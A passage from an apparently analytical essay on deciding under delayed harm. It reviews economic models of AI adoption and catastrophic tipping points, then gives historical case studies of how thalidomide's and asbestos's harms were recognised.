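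Without learning, the limit would be *b*/*d*, or 25 per cent. Learning by doing therefore justifies some adoption that would otherwise be too risky. If the probability of harm is 30 per cent, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But the planner will then know whether to continue, and the expected gain from continuing only if AI is harmless is 0.63. A smaller trial would not do better in this model, because it would reduce the expected loss in the first period but also be less likely to detect harm.

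If the planner cannot withdraw AI, more use still brings more information, but leaves the planner less able to act on it. With the same numbers, Gans's payoffs make full adoption best when the probability of harm is below about 15 per cent. Between about 15 and 29 per cent, the planner should start with partial use and expand it if no harm appears. Above that range, the planner should not start. (The draft's formula puts the upper limit at 33 per cent, but adoption at that level of risk has a negative expected value.)

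Gans compares these results with what he calls "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without releasing AI. He uses it to represent Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table gives his conclusions about the first period, compared with what a planner who cannot learn would do. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI even without learning, and a pessimistic planner would not.

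| How the planner learns | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, unchanged if pessimistic |

The two papers therefore disagree more about how evidence of harm arises than about economics. Gans argues that laboratory learning works well when a product behaves in use much as it does in tests, as drugs and building materials do. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a generative AI system might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, or help them by giving them new ways to learn, and a short laboratory study could miss either effect.

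### When use reveals harm slowly

Gans assumes that full use in one period is enough to expose any harm before the next period begins. His paper does not cover slower harm, but a small extension of his model does.

Let *φ* be the share of harms that full use would reveal within the first period. The planner stops if harm appears and otherwise continues. If AI is harmful, there is now a chance of 1 − *φ* that the planner continues by mistake and suffers the damage for a second period. When the planner can withdraw AI, the condition for full adoption becomes

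*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δφb* + *δ*(1 − *φ*)*d*).

With *φ* = 1, this is the same as Gans's condition. With *φ* = 0, the first period reveals nothing, and the limit returns to *b*/*d*. The numbers used above give these results:

| Share of harms visible within the period | Highest probability of harm at which to adopt |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 39% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 26% |
| None | 25% |

Learning raises the acceptable risk by 14 percentage points when every harm shows within the period, but by only about one point when a tenth of harms do. Latency therefore removes most of the case for learning by fast adoption. The planner can still withdraw AI at any time, but this is of little use while the harm that would justify withdrawal has yet to show. If latency is exponentially distributed, the 10 per cent row corresponds to a mean latency about ten times as long as the period.

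Wider use can reveal slow harm sooner if latency varies from person to person. Suppose a product will eventually injure 1,000 of its users, after ten years on average and with exponential latency. The first injury should appear within about four days, compared with about a year if the product will injure only ten. But by then the other 999 have already used the product and will be injured too. Some harms, such as kuru, also have a minimum latency, and adding users can't make them appear any sooner than that.

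One of Gans's examples has this problem. He suggests that a new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first but have broader effects on behaviour once many people use it. He takes this as a reason to release such systems sooner. Release may well be the only way to discover those effects. But if they take years to develop, releasing the next algorithm after a few months without apparent harm adds to the exposure before the effects of the last one are known.

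People can also learn by doing through limited trials, without faster general adoption. In a commentary for general readers, Gans (2024) himself recommends more small-scale experiments with AI while it is still possible to limit the damage, and reforms to make adoption easier to reverse. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses a policy of this kind. A regulator first decides whether an AI system may go straight to the public or must start with a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. A trial limits how many people a harmful system can reach, but it must last long enough for the harm to appear.

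### The case against waiting

Waiting delays the benefit of a step that turns out to be safe, and in the worked example the next step has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a gain of 10 is equivalent to 0.5 a year for ever, so if the step is safe, the decision-maker who waits 32 years gives up 32 years of that benefit. Discounting reduces the total value of those lost years, but a sick person who needed the benefit during them may lose it completely.

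The existing situation may also be dangerous. Suppose the next step, if safe, would remove a hazard people already face, so its gain is 30 instead of 10. Taking it at once would then be worth 4, even with a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. With a mean latency of 20 years, waiting would still be worthwhile, but the best wait would fall from 32 years to about 10. People who leave existing hazards out of their estimate will wait too long.

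In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the policy of allowing something new only after showing that it will do no harm. He argued that people could not act at all if they had to know in advance how every action would turn out. He also argued that if rules make new things more expensive to try, people will keep using older and more dangerous ones.

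Wildavsky thought that most improvements in safety had come from trial and error. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, he believed this was true of medicine, public health and product design, and that rules requiring today's safest practice prevent people from finding a safer one. He therefore preferred resilience (learning from errors and recovering from them) to anticipation (a central authority's attempts to predict and prevent dangers). Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* traces this preference to his doubts about how well anyone can foresee the future.

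These doubts apply to waiting too, since the decision-maker has to guess the latency to choose how long to pause. Pausing also keeps people from finding and correcting other faults through use.

But trial and error protects people only from errors they notice in time and can survive. Wildavsky's theory therefore fits a machine that breaks on its first day much better than a chemical that causes cancer after thirty years. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he believed resilience was usually the better strategy.

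One of his own arguments relies on the passage of time. He objected to banning very slightly toxic chemicals and drugs with long records of use, because manufacturers might replace them with others that people knew much less about. When many people have used a substance for forty years, most of its slow harms have had time to appear, unlike those of a new substitute. Caution about slow harm is then a reason to keep using the old product while researchers test the new one.

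## What should be done if an earlier step may already have set off a catastrophe?

When an earlier step may already have set off a catastrophe, people could reasonably argue for going on, since the damage is done and stopping would only give up the benefits, or for retreating while there is still time to limit the damage. Liski and Salanié find that the right response depends mainly on how much a retreat would reduce the damage.

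In their model, a planner controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in an epidemic. If the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe becomes inevitable but happens only after a random delay. The planner never sees the stock cross the threshold, only the catastrophe that follows.

### Two older approaches

Economists used to avoid this problem by making one of two assumptions about the past. Some assumed that the catastrophe happens as soon as the threshold is crossed, so every level reached without one must be safe. Under this assumption, *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) found a range of pollution levels at which the planner should keep pollution where it is. Going higher risks crossing the threshold, and going lower gives up benefits without reducing the risk.

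In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) also let the policymaker learn where the threshold lies by watching how the climate responds in each period. In their simulations, allowing for tipping points lowers peak warming under the best policy by up to 0.5°C.

Other economists assumed that the chance of a catastrophe in each period depends only on the current stock. The planner can postpone the catastrophe or prepare for it, but never becomes more confident of having escaped it, however many years pass without one. Liski and Salanié point out that this amounts to assuming the catastrophe is already on its way.

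The legacy is the chance that harm is already on its way. It is 0 if catastrophes are immediate and 1 if one is certainly on its way. If catastrophes are delayed, it can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Fast and slow routes to the same level

To calculate the legacy, start with the survival probability, *p*, which is the chance, judged from the very beginning, that no catastrophe would have happened by now. Let *Q* be the highest level the stock has reached, and let *G*(*Q*) be the prior probability that the threshold lies below it. There are two ways to have survived. Either the threshold is above *Q*, or the stock has crossed it and the catastrophe is still to come. Adding the two gives

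*p* = 1 − *G*(*Q*) + ∫ e^(−*α*(*t* − *T*(*s*))) d*G*(*s*), for all thresholds *s* below *Q*.

Here *t* is the present date, *T*(*s*) is the date at which the stock passed level *s*, and 1/*α* is the mean delay. The legacy, *π*, is the share of *p* that comes from the second way of surviving:

*π* = 1 − (1 − *G*(*Q*)) / *p*.

This is the continuous version of the earlier calculation for a series of separate steps.

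Liski and Salanié illustrate their model with an epidemic that may cause the health system to collapse. The mean delay is five periods. The threshold lies somewhere between 1 and about 400 infections (the units are arbitrary), and each doubling of infections within that range is equally likely to cross it, so the prior chance that the threshold is below 32 is 58 per cent.

Suppose one epidemic grows from 1 infection to 32 in 3.5 periods and another takes 35. The legacy is 50 per cent for the fast epidemic and 16 per cent for the slow one. If the threshold were low, the slow epidemic would probably have led to a collapse by now, so the lack of one is stronger evidence of safety. If the fast epidemic then stayed at 32 infections for ten periods without a collapse, its legacy would fall to 12 per cent.

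### What one more step costs

If no catastrophe is on its way, a further increase in the stock may set one off, and the planner then suffers all the damage. If one is already on its way, the increase cannot set it off again but may make it worse.

In Liski and Salanié's example of a skater on thinning ice, the damage depends on how far out the skater is when the ice breaks. A skater who suspects that the ice has already cracked should turn back if falling in near the shore is much less dangerous. If falling in is equally deadly everywhere, turning back achieves nothing, and the skater may as well keep enjoying the ice while it holds.

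Suppose that the planner does best to increase the stock for a while and then stop. At the stopping point, the gain from a small further increase equals its expected cost:

gain = *α*/(*α* + *δ*) × [(1 − *π*) × *h* × *D* + *π* × *D*′].

*h* is the chance that a small increase in the stock crosses the threshold, if the stock has not crossed it already. *D* is the total damage from a catastrophe, and *D*′ is the damage the increase would add to a catastrophe already on its way. *δ* is the discount rate.

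The factor *α*/(*α* + *δ*) discounts the damage because it comes later, so delay alone favours going further. In the epidemic example, a planner who knew that all past levels were safe would stop at about 42 infections if a collapse followed immediately, at 50 if the mean delay were 5 periods, and at about 70 if it were 20. Liski and Salanié call this effect trivial, though it depends on the ethical choice to discount later deaths.

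### When retreat would not help much

In the first version of the epidemic, a normal period's output is worth 1,000 and each death counts as a loss of 1. Infected people die at a rate of 0.1 per period. If the health system collapses, the planner loses control, output stays at 950 forever, the death rate doubles and infections grow by 1 per cent per period. The discount rate is 3 per cent.

These numbers give three targets:

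| What the planner believes | Best long-run level of infections |
| --- | --- |
| No collapse is possible | 300 |
| A collapse is already on its way | 110 |
| Past levels were safe, but higher ones may not be | 50 |

The target is higher if a collapse is already on its way than if none is. Suppose that infections stand at 50 and the planner considers allowing 1 per cent more. The extra output, less the cost of ordinary deaths, is worth about 8.3. If no collapse is on its way, the increase has about a 0.5 per cent chance of causing one, which would cost 2,000. After discounting for the delay, the expected cost is also about 8.3, so the planner should stop at 50. But if a collapse is already on its way, the increase costs only about 2.9, so the planner should allow it.

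Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers cases like this, where the stock starts below both targets and the "already on its way" target is the higher one. The planner should increase the stock and then hold it. A larger legacy justifies a higher final level, which they describe as fatalism.

From 32 infections, their stopping condition gives a final level of about 67 after the slow epidemic and about 81 after the fast one. The planner with the more alarming history should therefore allow more infections. When infections reach 81, there is a 65 per cent chance that a collapse has already been triggered. If no collapse comes, the planner gradually becomes confident that 81 was safe and stays there.

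Liski and Salanié also apply their model to a carbon budget, a limit on total emissions, where fatalism can go further. If emitting another tonne is always worth more than the damage it would add to a catastrophe already on its way, the best plan sets no limit when the legacy is above a critical level. The planner then emits at the maximum rate until the catastrophe happens.

This conclusion depends on the planner's values as well as the probabilities. In the epidemic, the planner counts a death as a loss of only a thousandth of one period's output, and Liski and Salanié acknowledge that the planner's behaviour is "at odds with what prudence would recommend". The conclusion also depends on there being only one catastrophe to set off. If going further could cause a second disaster, having probably caused the first would be a much weaker reason to continue.

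### When retreat limits the damage

Their second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the target is lower when a catastrophe is already on its way. The planner may do best to retreat, wait and then return. While the stock is below its previous peak, the planner tries nothing new, so the legacy falls with each period that passes without a catastrophe. Eventually the planner can be almost sure that the old peak was safe.

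The stock eventually rises to its old peak or to the level where a planner with no legacy would stop, whichever is higher. The legacy affects how deep and long the retreat should be, but not where the stock ends up.

In the second version of the epidemic, Liski and Salanié assume that a collapse raises the death rate from 0.1 to 0.25 and makes infections grow by 2 per cent per period. The discount rate is 2.3 per cent. Planning starts at 230 infections, which would also be the best long-run level if no collapse were possible. If a collapse were certainly on its way, the target would be 13.

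The best plan begins with a complete lockdown and then relaxes it gradually. Their equations give these results:

| Legacy at the start | Lowest level of infections | Periods until infections are back to 115 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 14 |
| 50% | 15 | 25 |
| 90% | 14 | 36 |

Even a 10 per cent legacy justifies reducing infections by almost nine-tenths, but this result is sensitive to the numbers. After a collapse, infections grow almost as fast as the planner discounts the future, so deaths in the distant future count nearly as much as deaths today. A collapse therefore multiplies the discounted deaths per infected person by about 19, compared with 3 in the first version, which makes it extremely valuable to reduce infections beforehand.

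The carbon budget gives a simpler rule for when to retreat. Suppose that emitting a tonne is worth 1, and that each tonne accumulated by the time of the catastrophe adds 3 to the damage. With the mean delay of five periods and a 3 per cent discount rate, removing a tonne avoids 2.6 in discounted damage if a catastrophe is on its way. If emissions have already gone beyond the level where a planner with no legacy would stop, the planner should retreat when the legacy exceeds about 38 per cent, and otherwise hold the stock steady.

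An earlier version of the paper, *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019), stated in its abstract that a rapid past increase leads to caution and less total experimentation. Neither of the 2026 theorems gives that result. A larger legacy leads to more experimentation in the fatalism case and leaves the final level unchanged in the retreat case.

It is also hard to tell which case applies to a real decision. Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had lenient policies early in the Covid-19 pandemic while Finland and Norway had strict ones. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable, and Liski and Salanié interpret this as a belief that the catastrophe was already on its way. But this explanation fits only the fatalism case. If reducing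 infections would have limited the damage, the same belief should have led Sweden to impose a stricter lockdown than its neighbours. Tegnell may also just have doubted that lockdowns would work for long, which is not a belief about past steps.

### Why good news can justify more caution

Guillouet and Martimort (2026) developed a related model at about the same time in *Acting in the Darkness*. In their model, the planner cannot reduce the stock. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, the chance of a catastrophe in each period jumps from zero to a fixed rate. A catastrophe ends all further benefits, whatever the size of the stock.

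In one example, the tipping point is either at 0, which the stock has already passed, or at 10. The stock grows each period by the level of activity, and a planner who ignored the future would choose a level of 2 in every period. Once the stock passes the tipping point, a catastrophe takes one period on average to arrive. The discount rate is 1 per cent.

If the planner knows that the tipping point is at 10, activity should start at 0.59. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it was at 0, activity should start at 1.85, because restraint would probably achieve nothing. After five periods without a catastrophe, that chance falls to about 6 per cent, and activity should fall to about 0.51. The planner becomes more cautious after this good news because it means a catastrophe can probably still be avoided.

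Guillouet and Martimort call this the "pseudo-learning effect" because the planner's only signal is survival. The effect agrees with Liski and Salanié's fatalism result, in which a smaller legacy also justifies more restraint.

With a threshold, a quiet period shows only that the stock has probably not crossed it yet, and the next increase may still do so. In the earlier examples, a quiet period made the next step safer because the steps were of the same kind, and evidence that the last one was harmless was also evidence about the next.

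Guillouet and Martimort find that activity should rise again in some cases. If the tipping point could lie anywhere up to a known limit, a planner who nears that limit becomes almost sure of having passed the tipping point. Little is then left to protect, so activity returns towards the level the planner would choose if they ignored the future. This also agrees with the fatalism result.

### When nobody remembers the quiet years

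Both models assume one planner who remembers the whole past and controls the whole future. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, instead consider a series of decision-makers who each hold office briefly. Each can see the current stock but ignores the evidence from years without a catastrophe, and starts from the same fixed belief about the tipping point.

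If these decision-makers overestimate the chance that the stock has already passed the tipping point, they see too little reason for restraint and act too freely. Guillouet and Martimort show that a cap on activity at the beginning can then make society better off. They offer this as a justification for the precautionary principle, that decision-makers should hold back when they lack reliable assurance of safety. An agency that kept records and passed lessons from one government to the next would have less need for a cap.

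If decision-makers instead underestimate the chance that they have already passed the tipping point, they may be too cautious, and the same formula can set a minimum level of activity.

The cap here corrects excessive pessimism, although people usually defend caps as a remedy for complacency. This is partly because the model allows only two tipping points, one at zero and one at a known higher level. It therefore leaves out decision-makers who believe that the danger is remote or does not exist, and who might also act too freely. The proof covers only a very brief cap, and only cases where the higher tipping point is either near enough or far enough away.

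Several countries may also share a stock. In a two-country example in their working paper, Liski and Salanié report that one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too. In most models of shared resources, by contrast, such a commitment gives the other country a reason to take more.

### How much depends on the delay

Liski and Salanié's planner knows the mean delay and the probability of each possible threshold, but in practice both are often guesses. If the fast epidemic stays at 32 infections for ten quiet periods, the legacy is 12 per cent with a mean delay of 5 periods but 43 per cent with a mean delay of 20. A planner who does not know which mean is right cannot tell from the quiet periods how long to stay in retreat.

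Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, consider policymakers who dislike being unsure of the probabilities. In their climate simulations, this dislike raises the optimal carbon tax, both because the policy changes the chance of tipping and because its effects differ before and after tipping.

The models also assume that a catastrophe on its way is equally likely to happen in every period. This makes the mathematics much easier, because all the planner needs to know about the past is the current stock, its highest past level and the legacy. But it can be misleading about how quickly the legacy falls during a wait. Suppose instead that a collapse always comes exactly five periods after the epidemic crosses the threshold. When the fast epidemic reaches 32 infections after 3.5 periods, no collapse could have happened yet, so the legacy is the full 58 per cent. If the planner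 then retreats and five periods pass without a collapse, the legacy is zero and the planner knows that none is on its way. With the random delay, the legacy would have fallen only from 50 to 27 per cent over the same five periods.

In Liski and Salanié's model, the delay also does not depend on the stock or the threshold, so reducing the stock limits the damage from a catastrophe but does not postpone it. The older models that assume a catastrophe is on its way often let the planner postpone it by reducing the stock, which seems more realistic for an ice sheet that melts faster in a warmer climate. Reducing the stock would then gain time as well as limit the damage, so the case for fatalism would be weaker. It would be weaker still if returning below the threshold soon enough could prevent the catastrophe. Guillouet and Martimort discuss adding this possibility to their model, but leave open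 how it would change the best policy when nobody knows where the tipping point is.

In both models, the planner gets no warning between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. If a reliable warning did come, the planner should begin a retreat immediately in the case where retreating limits the damage. In the case where it doesn't, confirmation that the stock has crossed the threshold removes a reason for restraint, and Guillouet and Martimort expect activity to increase.

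## What do thalidomide and asbestos show about slow harm?

Thalidomide and asbestos both injured thousands of people before anyone stopped their sale, but for different reasons. Thalidomide, a sedative, damaged children in the womb, and the damage was visible at birth about eight months later. Asbestos, a mineral fibre used in insulation and building materials, causes a cancer that usually takes more than thirty years to appear. A year between one launch and the next would have been long enough to reveal the harm from thalidomide, if anyone had been looking for it, but no practical pause could have revealed the cancer from asbestos.

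### From the first injury to the withdrawal

An embryo is vulnerable to thalidomide for only about seventeen days, from day 20 to day 36 after fertilisation (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Birth normally comes about 266 days after fertilisation, so the manifestation lag, from exposure to birth, is about 230 to 246 days.

The first known thalidomide victim, a girl with no ears, was born in West Germany on 25 December 1956, according to the Thalidomide Trust's *About Thalidomide*. Her father worked for Chemie Grünenthal, the company that developed the drug, and had given some to his pregnant wife. If the pregnancy was of normal length, the damage happened in late April or early May 1956. This first visible harm came nine months before the drug went on general sale, although *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016)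 points out that the cause was far from obvious at the time.

Grünenthal launched thalidomide as Contergan on 1 October 1957, according to the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm. The table counts months from that launch, and most of its entries come from *The History of Thalidomide*.

| Date | Months from launch | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1956 | −9 | First known affected child |
| April 1958 | 6 | British launch |
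| April 1959 | 18 | Grünenthal begins to receive reports of cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness |
| October 1959 | 24 | A neurologist, Voss, tells Grünenthal of three patients with nerve damage |
| September 1960 | 35 | Two doctors present a pair of similar limb deformities to German paediatricians |
| December 1960 | 39 | First report of nerve damage in a medical journal |
| June 1961 | 44 | A Sydney hospital stops using the drug |
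| November 1961 | 50 | Grünenthal withdraws the drug |
| July–August 1962 | 57–58 | Births of affected children fall sharply in Germany |

Grünenthal advertised thalidomide as completely harmless, and mice survived enormous doses of it. But the company's researchers had not measured how much of the drug reached the blood. George Somers, the British distributor's chief pharmacologist, suspected that the animals had absorbed very little. He later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice. By then Grünenthal was selling a similar liquid for children.

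Companies eventually sold thalidomide in 46 countries. In Germany it outsold its leading competitor by five to one, according to The Conversation's *Remind me again, what is thalidomide*. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, and up to 40 per cent of the badly affected babies died. The number of miscarriages is unknown.

Thalidomide was on sale in Germany for 50 months, and the manifestation lag accounts for only about eight of them. It would be unfair to blame doctors or the company for all of the other 42, because few pregnant women took the drug at first. Its use for morning sickness seems to have spread in Germany during the first half of 1959, so children harmed by that use would have been born from about September 1959. Recognising the harm and acting on it took a little over two years from then, still about three times as long as the harm took to appear.

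### Why recognition took so long

Thalidomide also damaged the nerves of adults who took it for a long time, and this harm developed more slowly than the birth defects. Voss's patients had taken the drug for a year, and the four patients in the first journal report, by the British doctor Florence, had taken it for at least eighteen months. Yet doctors traced the nerve damage to the drug about two years before they traced the birth defects to it. The patients with numb feet had taken the pills themselves, were often still taking them, and improved when they stopped. The damaged limbs appeared in children whose mothers might have taken only a few pills, eight months earlier.

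Many mothers did not remember taking thalidomide. Early in 1961, Widukind Lenz, the Hamburg paediatrician who later identified the cause in Germany, asked one affected family about drugs and received a list of ten that did not include Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about a fifth of the mothers in his first survey reported taking the drug, but half did when he asked about it by name. In Scotland, a doctor named Speirs questioned ten mothers of malformed babies, then their doctors, and got vague or negative answers from both. Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare* reports that he then had the prescription records searched and found evidence of thalidomide for eight of the ten. Some women could not have known they were taking it, because manufacturers also put thalidomide in combination remedies without always naming it.

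The short period of vulnerability made the pattern harder to see. *English translations of 3 early German papers* (Newman, 2014) includes a 1965 study by Edelgard Nowack. Only 82 of her 945 case records had dates precise enough to analyse. She counted from the mother's last period, which usually begins about two weeks before conception. Children with no external ears had nearly all been exposed between days 34 and 38, those with no arms between days 38 and 43, and those with an extra joint in the thumb between days 46 and 50. A woman who first took the drug on day 60 would probably have a healthy child. Before doctors understood this, healthy children looked like evidence that the drug was safe. Partly for this reason, Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide was the cause.

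A false belief also delayed the discovery of thalidomide's harm by several months. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker had details of 20 affected children, and five of the mothers had mentioned Contergan. He dismissed the connection because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used the drug widely and had no such cases. When he rechecked his larger collection of cases in November, he found 34 mothers who had taken Contergan.

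The deformity's rarity made the harm easier to notice. Many of the children had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk because the long bones are short or missing. A Munich doctor who saw a case in 1959 could find no other in the records of a Bavarian institution going back to 1913. Another doctor, in Krefeld, saw four cases of limb deformity in his clinic in the 1950s and then 13 in ten months, about forty times the earlier rate.

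In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride suspected thalidomide after only three cases. He delivered the first on 4 May 1961, and by 8 June there had been two more at his Sydney hospital, which had about 4,000 births a year. The case notes showed that thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had received. On 13 June, forty days after the first birth, he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. It helped that his records were complete and all his cases were in one building. In Germany, patients could buy the drug without a prescription, and the affected children were scattered among many clinics.

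Harm can be difficult to trace even when its cause is well known. Brazil still supplies thalidomide to treat a complication of leprosy. Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues (2011), in *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, found that limb defects like those thalidomide causes rose in a group of hospitals from 1.9 per 10,000 births in 1982–1999 to 3.1 in 2000–2008. But the increase was no longer clear when they left out specialist hospitals, which receive more high-risk pregnancies. They examined one year's cases closely and found two children who probably had thalidomide damage, though both mothers said they had not taken the drug. When exposure is this rare, a general count of limb defects would take too long to reveal it to be practical.

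### Lenz's two curves

On 11 and 12 November 1961 Lenz visited two more families, and both told him about Contergan, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*. He telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November. Seven years later he testified at the trial of the company's executives. Time's *Thalidomide on Trial* describes a graph he showed the court, in which phocomelia cases rose along the same curve as thalidomide sales, eight months later.

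The defence argued that statistics could not prove a cause. Any two products with growing sales in those years would have given similar curves, and Lenz had considered other explanations, including television sets and fallout. Comparing countries gave better evidence because companies had launched the drug at different times. Kennedy reports in *Thalidomide* (2016) that cases appeared seven or eight months after each launch. In Canada, where sales began in April 1961, the epidemic started no earlier than December. In Germany, cases fell sharply eight or nine months after the withdrawal. Warkany later called the end of the epidemic "the real proof". Few other causes could have started and stopped on that schedule.

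These launches were in effect staged, though nobody planned them that way. Britain's came only six months after Germany's, before any harm from the first German sales could have shown. Canada's came 42 months after Germany's, more than five times the manifestation lag. That was long enough for harm to appear, and German doctors had been describing affected children for well over a year. But nobody had yet identified the cause, so Canadian families were harmed anyway.

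### How people responded

Grünenthal withdrew the drug twelve days after Lenz called, and one day after a Sunday newspaper published his suspicions. British sales stopped within another week. Counted from Lenz's call, the response lag was very short, but some people had reason to act much earlier.

Medical Xpress (2018) cites a history of the disaster, *The Thalidomide Catastrophe*, for two of these warnings. In 1958 the American company Smith, Kline and French tested thalidomide and decided not to license it, partly because two women in the tests had deformed babies. In 1959 someone told a doctor at Grünenthal about other babies with birth defects. Historians still dispute when Grünenthal understood the danger. If it understood in 1959, part of the apparent delay in recognizing the harm was actually a delay in responding to it.

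The evidence about nerve damage is clearer. When Voss wrote in 1959, Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice", though it had been receiving reports of such symptoms for six months. In April 1960 a senior researcher, Heinrich Mückter, wrote in an internal document that the company must do everything it could to avoid a prescription requirement, because so much of its income came from over-the-counter sales. That year Contergan brought in almost half the company's revenue. Grünenthal did not move to make the drug prescription-only until May 1961, when at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage were known.

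McBride's warning also spread slowly. He told the distributor's Australian representatives of his suspicions, but the report reached the company's London office only on 21 November 1961, five months after his hospital in Sydney had stopped using the drug. A child exposed in mid-June 1961 would have been born in February 1962, so most of Germany's 927 affected births in 1962 could probably have been avoided if sales there had stopped when the hospital stopped using it.

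The withdrawal came too late for children already harmed in the womb, and it was incomplete. *Age-related changes in patients with upper limb thalidomide embryopathy* (Markiewicz, Stirling and colleagues, 2023) reports that some affected British children were born as late as May 1963, because people still had the pills. Swedish doctors and patients did not recognise the danger at first, since news reports used only the German brand name. Canada allowed sales until March 1962, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*. Spain did not complete its ban until January 1963 (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022, *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*).

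### Would an animal test have given earlier warning?

Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before people used it. Somers began such a test in November 1961, and by April 1962 he had published his finding that rabbits whose mothers had received the drug were born with shortened front legs. A rabbit's pregnancy lasts about a month, so the test could have given an early warning before the drug was launched.

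Grünenthal has maintained that its testing met the standards of the 1950s, but some companies did more. Researchers studying the sedative meprobamate, first described in 1954, bred treated rats and examined the offspring.

But a test on rats or mice might have been falsely reassuring. Mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits. In rats, the drug more often killed the embryos, which the mother's body then absorbed, so an experimenter who looked only for deformed newborns could have missed the effect. Thalidomide also breaks down in water unless the solution is acidic, and some later researchers who found no harm had probably given their animals an inactive product. An early indicator is useful only if the test can detect the harm, and in 1957 nobody knew which animal to use.

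### What the American refusal prevented

In 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under the law at the time, approval was automatic if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor responsible for the application, kept asking for more data. Doctors had not yet recognised that thalidomide harmed embryos, but Kelsey had read the reports of nerve damage and was concerned that a drug which harmed nerves might also harm an embryo. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

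Her refusal kept the drug off general sale and so almost certainly prevented thousands of injuries, but people were still exposed to it. Richardson-Merrell had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 of them later reported having deformed infants. These figures make it very hard to believe Coca and colleagues' claim that the drug harmed nobody in the United States.

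The company also learned nothing about the danger from the trials. People learn by doing only if somebody records what happens, and no law required doctors to record who received the drug or to follow them up. Seventeen infants were affected among 207 pregnancies, or about 8 per cent, while McBride estimated that 1.5 per cent of babies ordinarily have some abnormality. A researcher who had kept a list of the pregnant patients and checked the births could have noticed the difference. One obstetrician in Cincinnati published an article on his pregnant patients, but the company's medical director had written it, and it concentrated on late pregnancy, when the drug does not deform the child. It omitted more than a dozen malformations and stillbirths among babies the obstetrician had delivered.

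Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug works, to plan and report their trials, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Average yearly approvals of new drugs fell from 46 before the law to 16 in the following decade. Critics blamed the law for delaying useful medicines and making them more expensive. Kennedy, a clinical geneticist, writes that many doctors also became so afraid of birth defects that they left pregnant women with serious illnesses untreated, although the illness was usually the greater risk.

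### Asbestos and a lag of decades

Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, and asbestos causes most cases. Lanphear and Buncher (1992), in *Latent period for malignant mesothelioma of occupational origin*, collected 1,105 cases from earlier studies. The median time between first exposure to asbestos and the disease was 32 years, and 96 per cent of cases took at least 20. Later studies of Italian shipbuilding towns found a median of about 50 years. Differences in how heavily people were exposed explain part of the gap. The length of follow-up also matters, because researchers can measure the delay only in people who already have the cancer, and they find more of the slow cases as they follow workers for longer.

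Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, found that the death rate rises roughly in proportion to *t*^3.2, where *t* is the time since first exposure. The delay therefore does not follow the exponential pattern used in earlier examples. Ignoring other causes of death, the number of deaths up to time *t* rises as *t*^4.2. Of the deaths that occur within 40 years, only (10/40)^4.2, or 0.3 per cent, come in the first ten years, and 5 per cent in the first twenty. If the delay were exponential with a mean of 40 years, 35 per cent would come in the first ten. Ten years without a mesothelioma death after workers are first exposed to asbestos are therefore almost no evidence of safety.

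A manufacturer who relied on mesothelioma as the sign of danger would have had to open one factory and wait a generation before opening the next. But other signs appeared much earlier. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Merewether and Price examined 363 asbestos workers for a 1930 report to the British government and found asbestosis, or scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them. Among those with at least twenty years in the industry, about four-fifths had it.

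In the 1940s the American researcher Leroy Gardner found lung tumours in most of a small group of mice that had breathed asbestos. He wanted to repeat the experiment with better controls but died in 1946, and the companies that had paid for his work kept the cancer results out of the published report. In *Mortality from lung cancer in asbestos workers*, Doll (1955) studied 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in a British asbestos factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, when fewer than one such death would have been expected. In *Diffuse pleural mesothelioma and asbestos exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960) described 33 South African mesothelioma patients, all but one of whom had probably been exposed to asbestos.

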